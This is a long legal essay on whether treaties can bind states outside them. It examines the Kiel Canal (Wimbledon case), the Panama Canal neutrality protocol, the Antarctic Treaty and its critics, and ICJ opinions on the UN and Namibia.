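The Kiel Canal joins the North Sea to the Baltic across German territory. Germany built it and treated it as an internal waterway until 1919. Article 380 of the Treaty of Versailles then required Germany to keep the canal "free and open", on equal terms, to the merchant ships and warships of all nations at peace with it.

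The treaty was tested on 21 March 1921, when the director of canal traffic turned away the Wimbledon, an English steamship chartered by a French company. The ship was carrying 4,200 tons of munitions and artillery stores from Salonica to the Polish naval base at Danzig. Poland and Soviet Russia had been at war, and Germany had issued neutrality orders forbidding the transit of arms to either. France protested, but Germany refused to give way, and after eleven days the ship left to sail through the Danish straits instead.

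Britain, France, Italy and Japan sued Germany, and the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against it in the *Case of the S.S. "Wimbledon"* (1923). The judges found the wording of Article 380 categorical. They reasoned that the treaty made an exception only for countries at war with Germany, and that its drafters would have added another for wars between other states if they had wanted one. They found further support in the treaty's rules for Germany's other inland waterways, which Germany had to open only to the Allied and Associated Powers.

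Germany made two broader arguments. The first was that the right of passage was a servitude, a burden on its land of the kind that the Åland jurists had refused to recognise three years earlier, and that any such burden should be read as narrowly as possible. The Court declined to decide whether servitudes existed in international law at all. It accepted that a limit on sovereignty should be read narrowly where the text is doubtful, but not in a way that contradicts plain words. Germany's second argument was that no state could give up in advance its right to act as a neutral. The Court answered that making binding promises is itself an exercise of sovereignty. It ordered Germany to pay the French government 140,749 francs, somewhat less than the applicants had asked for.

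Every state in the Wimbledon case was a party to the Treaty of Versailles, including Poland, as the Permanent Court of International Justice noted in June 1923 when it allowed Poland to intervene. No outsider claimed a right, and nobody accused an outsider of breaking a duty. Yet lawyers often cite the case as if it had established that treaties can open canals to the whole world. The Court did say that the Kiel Canal had become an international waterway "for the benefit of all nations of the world", but it described what Germany owed as "contractual obligations", the language of an ordinary treaty.

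In one passage, however, the Permanent Court of International Justice went further, responding to Germany's fear that letting the arms through would compromise its neutrality. The Court noted that belligerent warships had used the Suez and Panama canals without anyone accusing the Ottoman Empire or the United States of taking sides. From this it drew the general rule that an artificial waterway between two open seas, once "permanently dedicated to the use of the whole world", is like a natural strait in that even a belligerent warship may pass without compromising the neutrality of the state that owns the banks.

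That rule affected Soviet Russia, which was not a party to the Treaty of Versailles. If the Wimbledon had gone through, it would have carried arms to Russia's enemy through a neutral country's canal. The Court said that Germany's neutrality would have remained "intact and irreproachable", which implies that Russia would have had no legal complaint. In legal terms, the canal's open status was opposable to Russia.

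This is the strongest support Wimbledon gives to objective regimes, and it is weak. The Court reasoned from what states had done at Suez and Panama and from "general opinion", which looks much more like custom than like a special power of the treaty. In any case, the law of neutrality did not clearly require a neutral state to stop arms in transit. And a state that has to tolerate a passing ship does not therefore have a duty to refrain from interfering with the canal.

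Judges Anzilotti and Huber dissented together, and the German judge, Schücking, dissented separately. Schücking (1923) thought that the right of passage was undoubtedly a servitude, which Germany had accepted voluntarily. The dissenting judges also distinguished between neutralising a canal and internationalising its use. The powers had neutralised Suez and, less completely, Panama. At Kiel they had only opened the canal to traffic, and Germany had never expressly given up its right to take special measures in wartime.

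The distinction did not win the case for Germany, but it helps show what we can infer from Kiel. Article 380 did not ban fighting in the canal, and it let Germany close the canal to its enemies. It gave other states rights and Germany duties, so outsiders had no neutral status to violate. The canal's dedication to the whole world did not last either, because Germany repudiated the treaty's waterway clauses in November 1936.

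### Panama and the 1977 treaty

In 1901, before the 1977 treaty, Britain and the United States had also made the right of passage at Panama conditional on good conduct. They agreed that the future canal would be open to ships of all nations "observing these Rules", which they copied in substance from the Suez convention. They left out any guarantee for states at war with the United States, which closed the canal to enemy ships in May 1917, after entering the First World War.

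The present regime comes from the treaty that Jimmy Carter and Omar Torrijos signed in Washington on 7 September 1977. It has been in force since October 1979, and its text is in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Treaty concerning the permanent neutrality and operation of the Panama Canal* (1980). Panama declares in the treaty that the canal is permanently neutral and open to peaceful transit by the vessels of all nations on equal terms. One stated purpose is to keep the canal, and therefore the isthmus, from becoming a target of reprisals in wars between other countries. Panama and the United States agree to maintain this neutrality. Since the end of 1999, only Panama may operate the canal or keep forces on Panamanian territory, unless the two countries agree otherwise.

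The two parties kept a privilege for their own warships, which are entitled to pass "expeditiously" and, under an amendment the US Senate added, may go to the head of the line in an emergency. Ships of other countries are entitled to equal treatment among themselves, but they do not share this privilege.

Suppose C, the outsider from the island example, has joined neither this treaty nor its protocol, and asks to send a frigate through the canal. Article III entitles the warships of all nations to transit at all times, without inspection and whatever their armament, origin or destination. The parties plainly meant to give this right to every state. The law presumes that C assents to a right in its favour, and C's request to pass confirms that assent.

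Under Article 36, C must also comply with the conditions attached to the right. The frigate must pay its tolls and commit no act of hostility while in the canal. Panama may ask for a certificate that the frigate has met the health and quarantine rules, and for an assurance that C will pay for any damage it causes. If C refuses to pay, Panama can turn the frigate away. If the frigate opens fire during its passage, C has broken a condition of its right.

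Now suppose that C never sends a ship, and instead fires a missile at the locks. It has claimed no right under the treaty, so it has no conditions to break. But other law usually forbids the attack already, so the treaty adds no new duty. The UN Charter forbids C to use force against Panama, and if C is fighting a third country, the law of neutrality forbids it to carry the war into Panamanian territory.

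The hard case is a war between C and Panama in which C is lawfully defending itself and the canal is carrying Panama's military supplies. The ordinary laws of war might then allow C to treat the locks as a military target, and only a neutral status that bound C would protect them. Even the treaty's parties could disagree about how far the regime extends here, because the clause on reprisals mentions conflicts between "other nations". But accepting objective regimes would make a difference in this case, and the practice of ships passing through canals doesn't show whether C is bound.

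### Why have a protocol?

The parties to the Panama Canal neutrality treaty created a short protocol that any state may join. The Netherlands published it in Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake de permanente neutraliteit en exploitatie van het Panamakanaal* (1984). States that join acknowledge the regime of permanent neutrality and associate themselves with its aims. They agree "to observe and respect" it in war and peace, and to ensure that ships on their registers follow the rules. The protocol takes effect for each state when that state deposits its accession with the Organization of American States (OAS).

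A state that joins the treaty gets no better terms of passage, since the treaty already gives equal access to everyone. It does promise in writing to respect the canal's neutrality, and Article 35 of the Vienna Convention requires such a promise before a treaty can put a duty on an outsider. If the canal's neutrality already bound every state, the promise would be largely redundant.

A supporter of objective regimes can fairly reply that states often confirm in writing duties they already have, and that to "acknowledge" a regime suggests it exists before anyone joins. Even on this view, the protocol would have some use, because the duty to supervise one's own merchant ships is new. So the protocol doesn't disprove the doctrine, but its drafters chose to ask each state to respect the regime rather than rely on the doctrine to bind states that hadn't joined.

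### The American threat and Panama's campaign

The most serious recent challenge to the canal's status has come from the United States, one of the treaty's two parties. In January 2025 Donald Trump, then president-elect, declined to rule out military or economic coercion to gain control of the canal. In his inaugural address on 20 January he said "we're taking it back," complaining that Panama was overcharging American ships and that China was operating the canal.

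The United States consented to the treaty, so the legal reply to this does not depend on objective regimes. If tolls are too high, the United States can rely on Article III, which requires them to be just and reasonable. If another country really were running the canal, that would breach the rule that only Panama may operate it. Neither complaint would entitle the United States to take over the canal.

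The terms on which the United States ratified leave room for argument about the use of force. One amendment gives each party the right to act against any threat to the canal or to peaceful transit. A separate condition goes further: if the canal is closed or its operations are interfered with, each country may independently take the steps it "deems necessary", including military force in Panama, to reopen it or restore operations. An American government could try to read "interfered with" very broadly. However, any such action must aim to get the canal working again, and the amendment provides that US action "shall never be directed against the territorial integrity or political independence of Panama". A permanent seizure would be very hard to reconcile with these limits.

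The treaty's ratification terms leave Panama and the United States free to agree on a US military presence in Panama after 1999. In April 2025 they signed a memorandum that lets US personnel train at sites under Panamanian control.

Panama has meanwhile been collecting accessions to the protocol. Switzerland deposited its instrument on 21 July 2026, and the OAS counted it as the 41st state to join, according to Día Día's *Suiza deposita en la OEA su adhesión al Tratado de Neutralidad*. Singapore joined on 5 November, a month after announcing its decision during a visit by Panama's president, José Raúl Mulino, according to Newsroom Panama's *Singapore Joins Panama Canal Neutrality Treaty* (2026). That brought the total to 42. Dominguez (2026), writing for Panama's foreign ministry, gives the same figure for mid-November in *Panamá impulsa la adhesión de Austria al Tratado de Neutralidad Permanente*.

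Some sources still give lower totals. Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists only 28 accessions to the *Protocol to the Treaty concerning the permanent neutrality and operation*, the last by Ecuador in July 1986. The entry is useful mainly for the early dates. Vietnam acceded first, in November 1979. Egypt acceded in 1981, Britain in 1982 and Israel in 1983.

Forty-two states have acceded, so most of the 193 members of the United Nations have still made no such promise. Newsroom Panama describes Singapore's accession as expanding the canal's multilateral protection, which is true in a limited sense. Singapore has promised to respect the canal's neutrality and to see that its large merchant fleet follows the rules, but not to defend the canal. Its accession also puts no new duty on the United States, which has had its own duties since 1979. Panama's campaign for accessions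 makes more sense as politics, because a government thinking of seizing the canal would now face more states that have formally endorsed the canal's neutrality. Panama is still asking states to join. In November its ambassador in Vienna, Javier Caraballo, appealed to Austria's own tradition of neutrality, and according to Dominguez, the Austrian infrastructure minister, Peter Hanke, said he hoped his country would join as soon as possible.

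## Does the Antarctic Treaty bind states outside it?

Finland and Panama accepted limits on land that other countries recognised as theirs. Seven countries claim parts of Antarctica, but most other countries don't recognise those claims, and one large sector is unclaimed. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 therefore can't bind outsiders the way the 1856 ban bound Finland, by staying with the land when it passed to another state. If it binds them, a group of interested states must have had the power to settle the continent's status for everyone. Waldock used Antarctica as an example in 1964, and lawyers have argued about it ever since.

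### The clauses that concern outsiders

Twelve states signed the treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. They were the seven claimants (Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom) and Belgium, Japan, South Africa, the Soviet Union and the United States. The treaty has been in force since June 1961, has no end date, and covers the area south of 60 degrees south.

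Article I of the Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes. It prohibits military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and weapons tests, but allows soldiers and military equipment to support research. Article V bans nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Whether the ban on explosions binds outsiders matters little in practice, because only Israel, of the nine countries thought to have nuclear weapons, has not joined the treaty.

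Article IV postpones the question of sovereignty. The seven claimants don't give up their claims, and the other parties don't have to recognise them. No activity in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can strengthen or weaken a claim, and "no new claim, or enlargement of an existing claim" is allowed. According to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020), the United States and Russia each maintain a "basis of claim", meaning they have claimed no territory but think their past activities would entitle them to make a claim.

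Article VII opens all areas and stations to inspection by observers at all times. The US National Academies explain that each party with a vote may appoint observers. Parties must also give advance notice of expeditions, including any that set out from their territory. If a state outside the treaty sends an expedition from a port in Chile, Chile must therefore give notice of it, although the outside state has no duty to report it.

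Like the last words of Article 9 of the Svalbard Treaty, these clauses mostly describe the place rather than the states that must obey. Article X comes closest to addressing outsiders. Each party promises to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the United Nations Charter, so that no one acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles or purposes. "No one" includes outsiders, and supporters of an objective regime rely on those words, but only the parties make the promise. If an outsider started building a missile silo, Article X would require a party such as Chile to try to stop it by lawful means, but would not change the outsider's own duties. Drafters who thought the treaty already bound everyone would more naturally have written that everyone must comply.

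Article VI also counts against the view that the treaty binds outside states. It preserves the rights of "any State" on the high seas in the area. The drafters could evidently refer to states in general when they wanted to, and they did so here to protect those states' rights.

### Who belongs and who decides

Under Article XIII, any UN member may join the treaty, but a state outside the UN needs an invitation approved by all the voting parties. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Environment* (2026) lists 58 parties as of January 2026, all of them UN members. That leaves 135 UN members outside the treaty, including Indonesia, Nigeria, Mexico and Egypt.

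Only the treaty's 29 Consultative Parties vote on decisions. They are the twelve original signatories and 17 states that joined later. The other 29 parties accept the rules but take no part in making them. *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty* (Ferrada, 2026) describes how a state becomes a Consultative Party. It must carry out substantial scientific research in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition. Since 1998 it must also be bound by the treaty's environmental protocol. Every existing Consultative Party must agree, so each has a veto in practice. The twelve original signatories never have to meet these tests. Under Article IX, a state that joined later keeps its consultative status only while it continues the research.

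### Could twelve states settle the status of a continent?

The best argument for an objective regime is that all seven states with claims in Antarctica joined the treaty, as did the two powers with a basis of claim. Every state that could plausibly act as A, the island owner that invited C in, has therefore promised not to. An outsider that wants a base there could get permission from a state with a claim to the land only if that state broke its promise.

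This argument depends on the claimants having title to the territory they claim. A state outside the treaty that rejects all seven claims, as most states do, has no reason to think that the claimants could regulate Antarctica by agreeing among themselves. The argument also fails in the unclaimed sector, where no state had title to limit.

Supporters also appeal to the general interest. According to the treaty's preamble, it is in the interest of all mankind that Antarctica should be used only for peaceful purposes. That is hard to dispute, but a treaty's importance alone does not bind states that stay out of it, as Schweisfurth argued about the Test Ban Treaty.

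The remaining argument is that other states have long accepted the arrangement. Chile's delegate told a committee of the UN General Assembly in November 1983 that states and international bodies had given it "tacit acceptance", according to the United Nations' *Summary Record of the 42nd Meeting* (1983). His examples were the UN Secretary-General's reports, which had praised the treaty as a precedent for disarmament, and resolutions such as one from a conference of the Food and Agriculture Organization. These show that international officials and delegates liked the results, but they are much weaker evidence that Nigeria or Indonesia had taken on a duty. The committee was also debating the arrangement because some outside states objected to it.

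Even some states that joined the treaty doubted its general standing. The Dutch Treaty Database's *The Antartic Treaty* reproduces their declarations. When Romania acceded in 1971, it objected that Article XIII was not open enough, since a treaty concerning the whole international community should be open to universal participation. In 1980, Uruguay proposed negotiating a "general and definitive statute on Antarctica" that would take everyone's interests into account, so it evidently did not think the 1959 treaty was already one.

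The parties' later drafting supports the same conclusion. In 1980 they concluded a convention on Antarctic marine life that states outside the Antarctic Treaty could join. Under Articles III and IV, every member, whether or not it belongs to the Antarctic Treaty, accepts that treaty's rules on peaceful use, territorial claims, nuclear explosions and the high seas in its relations with other members. *Legitimacy of the Antarctic Treaty System* (2021) names Namibia, Mauritius, Panama, Vanuatu and the Cook Islands among the convention's members outside the treaty. These states have therefore agreed to the core of the Antarctic Treaty without joining it. As with the Panama protocol, the drafters asked for outsiders' written consent instead of assuming that the older treaty already bound them.

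### What scholars have concluded

Jacobsson's 438-page doctoral thesis at Lund University, *The Antarctic Treaty System* (1998), examines this question. Jacobsson treats the consent rule as a basic rule of international law but accepts that it has exceptions, and that some treaties may, by their nature, create regimes that are valid for all states. Jacobsson concludes that the Antarctic Treaty is not one of them. This conclusion carries more weight than it would from someone who rejects objective regimes altogether.

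Jacobsson argues that outsiders are still bound by some of the treaty's provisions, which have become customary international law because the international community has accepted and recognised them. On this view, each provision needs its own evidence of acceptance. For instance, most states might regard a ban on military bases as law without accepting that 29 governments may decide how everybody else behaves in Antarctica.

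In *Le traité sur l'Antarctique comme traité objectif*, Chan-Tung writes that lawyers usually regard the Antarctic Treaty as objective, creating both rights and duties for states outside it. Earlier writers explained this effect by one of three approaches, which Chan-Tung calls collective, individual and normative. Chan-Tung combines them and redefines an objective treaty as one that its parties can make indirectly effective against outsiders, by using lawful means to persuade them not to endanger the regime.

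This definition describes well how Article X works, and it fits the facts of Antarctic diplomacy. But it leaves out most of what made the doctrine controversial. If an outsider has to be persuaded to agree, it is bound by its own agreement, and the consent rule still holds. The definition also provides no legal answer to an outsider that refuses.

### Malaysia's challenge at the United Nations

The treaty's standing with outsiders came under serious pressure in the early 1980s, when the Consultative Parties began negotiating rules for mining. Interest in Antarctic oil had grown after the 1973 oil crisis, and in 1977 the parties had recommended a moratorium, under which governments would urge "their nationals and other states to refrain from all exploration and exploitation" while they worked on a regime. Francioni (1986), in *Legal Aspects of Mineral Exploitation in Antarctica*, considers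 whether outsiders could ignore the moratorium and finds the question theoretical, because the recommendation was a policy of voluntary restraint that did not legally bind even the parties. The parties also proposed only to urge other states to hold back, without claiming that those states were obliged to.

Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir bin Mohamad, began the challenge in 1982. In March 1983 the heads of government of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, met in New Delhi and called for a UN study of Antarctica. Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda then put Antarctica on the General Assembly's agenda for the first time.

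They objected mainly to the way decisions were made. In the committee debate of 28 November 1983, Malaysia's delegate complained that states were being asked to accept the treaty's rules without any say in them, and that they couldn't afford the research that would earn them a say. He said that a few countries were negotiating a mining regime in secret, and questioned whether any group had the moral or legal right to appoint itself manager of Antarctica. Antigua and Barbuda's delegate called it arrogant for "a handful of countries" to make decisions for everyone else, and demanded that the Consultative Parties expel South Africa, then under apartheid, from their group.

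Richard Woolcott of Australia replied for the Consultative Parties. He argued that the treaty was open to all countries, kept the peace and protected the environment, and that trying to replace it could lead to an arms race or new territorial claims. He added that under international law only its parties could revise or replace it. That last point is correct, but it relies on the principle that a treaty belongs to its parties, which also means they can't impose it on outsiders such as Malaysia. Woolcott didn't suggest that the treaty already bound Malaysia.

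The critics did not object to the ban on military activity. Malaysia's delegate said nobody could seriously dispute that Antarctica should be used only for peaceful purposes. Antigua and Barbuda wanted to keep nuclear weapons and armed forces off the continent, and denied wanting to scrap the treaty. The New Delhi declaration had gone further, stating that Antarctica "should continue forever to be used exclusively for peaceful purposes", which repeats the treaty's preamble almost word for word. The critics' challenge therefore weakened the claim that outside states had accepted the whole regime, but it also provided some of the best evidence that they accepted its central rule.

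On 15 December 1983 the General Assembly asked the Secretary-General for a comprehensive study of Antarctica, which appeared in the autumn of 1984 with the views of 54 states. In October 1983 The Christian Science Monitor's *United Nations turns the heat on Antarctica's 16-nation 'club'* had reported that Malaysia and most other developing countries were not claiming Antarctica as the common heritage of mankind, the principle that an area belongs to no state and its resources should benefit everyone. Some critics later went further, and by August 1985 African heads of state had adopted a resolution, sponsored by Mauritius, declaring Antarctica the common heritage of mankind.

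### Minerals, the 1991 protocol and Malaysia's accession

The Consultative Parties continued negotiating and, in June 1988, adopted the *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*. Its preamble refers to their "special responsibility" to ensure that "all activities in Antarctica" are consistent with the Antarctic Treaty. This goes further than Article X because it covers everyone's activities and presents the Consultative Parties as guardians of the continent. But assigning themselves this responsibility did not create a duty for other states. The convention never took effect because Australia and France withdrew their support in 1989.

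In 1991 the parties instead adopted *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty*, which came into force in 1998. It bans all mineral activity except scientific research and requires its parties to assess the likely effects of their activities in Antarctica in advance. Article 13 requires the Consultative Parties' meetings to draw a non-party's attention to anything it does that affects the protocol's aims. The drafters would probably have used stronger language if they had thought that such a state was breaking the law.

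The mining ban removed much of what had angered the critics, because no closed group would now divide up Antarctic oil. The critics' influence on the ban is less clear. The minerals convention collapsed because two claimant states turned against it, citing environmental reasons.

The United Nations debated Antarctica every year at first, then every two years and finally every three, as Beck (2006) notes in *The United Nations and Antarctica, 2005*. The General Assembly dropped the item after 2005. A supporter of objective regimes might call that acquiescence, since outsiders had a forum for protest and stopped using it. But they may have lost interest once there was no prospect of mining. They also never withdrew their complaint about who makes the decisions, and critics still press it. *Legitimacy of the Antarctic Treaty System* argues that freezing the claims immediately benefited a select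 few states and offers the rest of the world much less.

Malaysia moved from challenging the treaty to working with its members. Tepper and Haward (2005), in *The development of Malaysia's position on Antarctica*, attribute the change to a mixture of domestic politics and foreign interests. Malaysian scientists began travelling to Antarctica as guests of the Australian and New Zealand programmes. Mahathir visited the Antarctic Peninsula in the 2001–02 summer, and the parties invited Malaysia to their 2002 meeting with a possible accession in mind, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Malaysia attends Treaty meeting*. By 2004 Mahathir, who had started the challenge, was recommending that Malaysia join, and it did so on 31 October 2011. The Centre for International Law's *1959 Antarctic Treaty* shows no other member of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations as a party. Antigua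 and Barbuda has still not joined.

Chan-Tung's account fits this history closely. The parties invited Malaysia, their leading critic, in, shared their facilities with it, and after nearly thirty years obtained its consent. Its accession is therefore poor evidence that the treaty had bound it before 2011. Malaysia's conduct before it joined also doesn't show whether the treaty bound it, because its scientists went to Antarctica with countries that were already following the rules.

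Two more outsiders, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, joined in 2024. The most relevant recent event for other states considering joining was the Consultative Parties' meeting in Hiroshima in May 2026, where Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all sought a vote and none got one. Ferrada writes that the formal discussion was mostly about science, and Russia doubted whether Canada did enough research, but that the war in Ukraine also mattered. Ukraine has a veto, Belarus has supported Russia's invasion, and the Belarusian and Canadian applications had become politically linked over several years. In 1983 the Consultative Parties could answer their critics by saying that other states were free to join. An outsider can now reply that Canada has belonged to the treaty since 1988 and still has no vote.

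### A military base in the unclaimed sector

Suppose C, the outsider from the earlier examples, has joined neither the Antarctic Treaty nor any of the later agreements. It builds a barracks, a runway and a radar station in the sector that no country claims.

Article I of the treaty prohibits this kind of base, but C never accepted Article I, so under the consent rule C has not broken the treaty. But the treaty binds the countries whose help C would probably need. The ports and airfields closest to Antarctica are in Argentina, Australia, Chile, New Zealand and South Africa, all Consultative Parties. If Chile let C's supply planes refuel at Punta Arenas, two and a half hours' flight from the continent, it would breach its own duty under Article X. The parties could protest, refuse C the use of their ports and stop their companies from working on the base. They could not bomb it, because Article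 X requires them to act consistently with the UN Charter.

They could also send inspectors to land nearby and photograph the radar, because C has no recognised sovereignty over the ice. But the treaty would give the inspectors no right to go inside without C's permission.

The rights of claimant states don't help here, because there is no claimant whose permission C should have sought. If C moved the base to the sector that Norway claims, Norway could object as the sovereign, without relying on the treaty. C would answer that it had never recognised Norway's title. Most other states haven't either, and Article IV leaves the claim as strong or weak as it was when the treaty took effect. On the Antarctic Peninsula, where the claims of Argentina, Chile and the United Kingdom overlap, C would face three such objections, each based on a title that the other two states dispute.

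Only custom could give C itself a duty to leave. The case for a customary ban on military bases is reasonably good, because both the treaty's members and its critics supported one. If C's leaders endorsed the New Delhi declaration, C would have trouble denying that the ban binds it, even on the strict view that custom binds only states that have recognised it. On that view, C would be free to stay if it had never said anything about Antarctica. State practice also provides little support for the ban, since few outsiders could have afforded a base in Antarctica or had any use for one.

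Even if the customary rule exists, C could defend the base as a research station with military staff, which the treaty allows its parties to have. Malaysia's delegate complained in 1983 that soldiers often manned the existing stations. *Challenges to Substantive Demilitarisation in the Antarctic Treaty Area* points out that Article I leaves all its key terms undefined, including "peaceful purposes" and "measures of a military nature". A customary rule copied from Article I would be just as vague. The radar might be for studying the upper atmosphere, and C has no duty under the treaty to let anyone check.

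Suppose that C also starts mining. The 1991 ban binds only the protocol's parties, and customary law probably demands less. Francioni argued in 1986 that general international law already limited mining in Antarctica by anyone. In his view, a mining state would have to avoid massive damage to the environment, could not claim exclusive control of the area, and would owe the international community a share of the revenue, perhaps 5 to 10%. C could then mine if it met these conditions, even though the protocol's parties may not mine there at all. Francioni derived two of these limits from the common heritage principle, whose legal implications he admitted were still rather uncertain.

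If C went on to claim the land around its base, the treaty's members would have difficulty challenging the claim in law. Article IV forbids new claims, but C has not accepted it. Under the older law, a state could acquire ownerless land by occupying it, and the US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes argued in 1924 that a claim based on discovery was valid only if actual settlement followed. C could at least argue that its garrison counted as settlement. The common heritage principle would rule the claim out, but Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom have denied that the principle applies to Antarctica. Those three states could still refuse to recognise C's claim, just as most states refuse to recognise theirs.

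## How far have international courts gone?

No international court has ruled on a base like C's in Antarctica, or on whether the demilitarised status of any territory binds a state outside the treaty that created it. Judges have dealt with related questions in two other kinds of case. In the first, they considered whether a non-member may act as though an international institution had no legal existence. In the second, they considered which obligations a state had to accept when it took over land from another state.

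### The United Nations and states outside it

In September 1948 gunmen in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator in Palestine. The UN wanted to claim compensation for attacks on its staff, but lawyers were unsure whether an organisation, rather than a state, could bring an international claim. Israel, the likely defendant, was not yet a UN member. In December the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which carries authority but does not bind anyone. The Assembly asked whether the UN could claim against a government responsible for injuring one of its agents, both for its own losses and for the victim's.

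In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice began by considering whether the UN had legal personality, meaning that it could hold rights of its own and assert them. The Charter did not settle this. The Court inferred that the UN had legal personality from the tasks its members had given it, which it could hardly perform if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together every time.

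That reasoning rests on what the members had agreed, so it explains only claims against members. The Court addressed non-members in a single sentence, saying that fifty states, "representing the vast majority of the members of the international community", had the power to create an entity with "objective international personality", and not just a personality that they alone recognised.

Fifty states had taken part in the San Francisco conference that adopted the Charter, and Poland signed later as the 51st founding member. The Court cited no precedent for the power it described and did not say how large a majority was needed. Fifty was a bigger share of the world's states then than it would be now, because most of Africa and much of Asia were still under colonial rule.

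The practical effect on a non-member state is small. The state cannot answer a UN claim by saying that the UN doesn't exist in law. The UN may protest, ask for an inquiry, negotiate, or propose going to a tribunal, but a tribunal can hear the case only if the state consents.

More importantly, the International Court of Justice assumed that the state concerned was responsible for the injury, and declined to say how that responsibility might arise. Members had promised in the Charter to give the UN "every assistance", and had made further promises in other agreements, but a non-member had made no such promises. Every state has general duties about the treatment of foreigners, but the Court held that claims for breach of those duties normally belong to the victim's own country. So the UN could bring a claim against a non-member, but the Court never identified a duty to the UN that the non-member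 might have broken.

All the judges agreed that the UN could claim for its own losses, even from a non-member. They split eleven to four on whether it could also claim for the victim's losses. The margin was the same for claims against members and non-members, which suggests that the judges were not divided over the effect on non-members. Israel joined the UN in May 1949, a month after the opinion.

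### South West Africa after the League

After the First World War, Germany gave up its colony of South West Africa, now Namibia. The League of Nations entrusted it to South Africa under a mandate, which required South Africa to govern the territory for the benefit of its inhabitants and report to the League every year. When the League dissolved in April 1946, South Africa argued that the mandate had ended too, and it wanted to annex the territory. The General Assembly asked the Court what obligations South Africa still had and whether it could change the territory's status on its own.

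In *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950), the International Court of Justice held that South Africa's mandate had survived the League of Nations, because its duties to the inhabitants had never depended on the League's existence. The Court added that South Africa's authority over the territory came from the mandate, so if the mandate had lapsed, the authority would have lapsed too. The judges agreed unanimously that South Africa could not change the territory's status without the UN's consent. By twelve votes to two, they held that it must now send its reports to the UN.

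Under the ruling, a status can outlast the institution that supervised it, but South Africa was not an outsider. It had accepted the mandate in 1920, and the Court noted that every member of the League, including South Africa, had recognised the territory's international status. The Court also relied on South Africa's statements, including one from April 1946, when its representative told the League that his government would regard the League's dissolution "as in no way diminishing its obligations".

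The judges went back to requiring consent when the Assembly asked about the UN's new trusteeship system, which replaced the mandates. They found, by eight votes to six, that South Africa had no duty to place the territory under this system, because doing so required an agreement and "no party can impose its terms on the other party".

*Separate Opinion by Sir Arnold McNair* (McNair, 1950) contains the broadest statement about objective regimes. McNair, the British judge, wrote that a group of great powers, or a large number of states, will sometimes "assume a power" to create a new regime by treaty. The regime then gains acceptance beyond the treaty's parties and acquires "an objective existence". He thought this happened when some public interest was at stake, and often in the peace settlement after a great war. His examples were the jurists' 1920 report on Åland and the Wimbledon judgment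 on the Kiel Canal. He considered the mandates a stronger case than Åland, because thirty states had made the peace treaties that set them up and the interest involved reached far beyond Europe.

His legal analysis was more cautious than this passage. He described the mandate as partly a contract and partly a conveyance, a document that transfers or creates property rights. As a conveyance, it gave South Africa rights of possession and government that held against the whole world or, he added, at least against League members and any other state that had recognised the mandate. The duties he described fell on whichever state controlled the territory. He used the theory mainly to explain why the mandate had lasted, and quoted the American chief justice John Marshall's view that a vested right can survive the power that created it.

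McNair also disagreed with the majority about whether South Africa had to report to the UN. South Africa had promised to report to the League's Council, which no longer existed, and he found no legal ground for putting the UN in its place. Doing so, he wrote, would impose "a new obligation" on South Africa and be "a piece of judicial legislation". Although McNair wrote more boldly about objective regimes than any other judge, he was unwilling to add a duty to report even for the state that had accepted the mandate.

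### Namibia and the duty to assist

South Africa stayed in the territory on its own terms. In 1966 the General Assembly declared the mandate over, and in 1970 the Security Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal in Resolution 276. The Council then asked the Court what this meant for other states.

The International Court of Justice (1971) held by thirteen votes to two that South Africa had to withdraw from Namibia, and by eleven to four that UN members had to recognise that its presence there was illegal and avoid dealings that implied it was legal. For example, members could not send consuls to Namibia or make economic arrangements that would entrench South African rule there. They could still recognise the registration of births, deaths and marriages, because ignoring those records would only hurt the inhabitants.

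Several states, including Switzerland and the two Germanys, were outside the UN at the time. The Court accepted that Articles 24 and 25 of the Charter, which give Security Council decisions their force, did not bind non-members. But it held that the end of the mandate and the illegality of South Africa's presence were "opposable to all States", so no state could treat that presence as lawful. It added that a state that dealt with South Africa over Namibia could not expect the UN or its members to recognise the result.

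Suppose C had stayed out of the UN and bought a licence from South Africa to mine Namibian diamonds. If the Court had stopped there, most of the world would have regarded the licence as worthless, but C would have wronged no one by buying it. But the Court added that "it is for non-member States to act in accordance with those decisions", and wrote in its formal answer that it was "incumbent upon" non-members to assist the UN's action. Taken at face value, those words would have required C to refuse the licence. No other ruling discussed here comes as close to imposing a duty of conduct on an outsider.

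The Court did not explain where that duty came from. Its wording was weaker than in a neighbouring paragraph, where it said members were "under obligation". If the duty was still a legal one, it most likely came from customary law. International lawyers now widely accept that all states must refuse to recognise or support certain serious breaches of international law, and the International Law Commission included a rule to that effect in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. On this reading, customary law already forbade C to help South Africa hold Namibia unlawfully, and the UN's decisions established that South Africa's control was unlawful. The other reading, that the UN's decisions bound C by themselves, is hard to reconcile with the Court's own statement about Articles 24 and 25.

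Even on the cautious reading, the UN's decisions affected C. A mining licence from South Africa could have been valid before the mandate ended but was not valid afterwards, and C had no vote on the change.

### Article 2(6) of the Charter

Under Article 2(6) of the UN Charter, the UN "shall ensure" that non-members follow the Charter's principles so far as international peace and security require. Those principles include the peaceful settlement of disputes and the ban on force.

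Hans Kelsen, an Austrian-born jurist who wrote a leading early commentary on the Charter, read the clause as an attempt to extend the Charter's rules to states that had never accepted them. He recognised that this broke with existing law. Other lawyers replied that the duty falls on the UN and its members, who must use whatever lawful influence they have. The wording supports their reading, since it is addressed to the organisation. Article X of the Antarctic Treaty works in much the same way.

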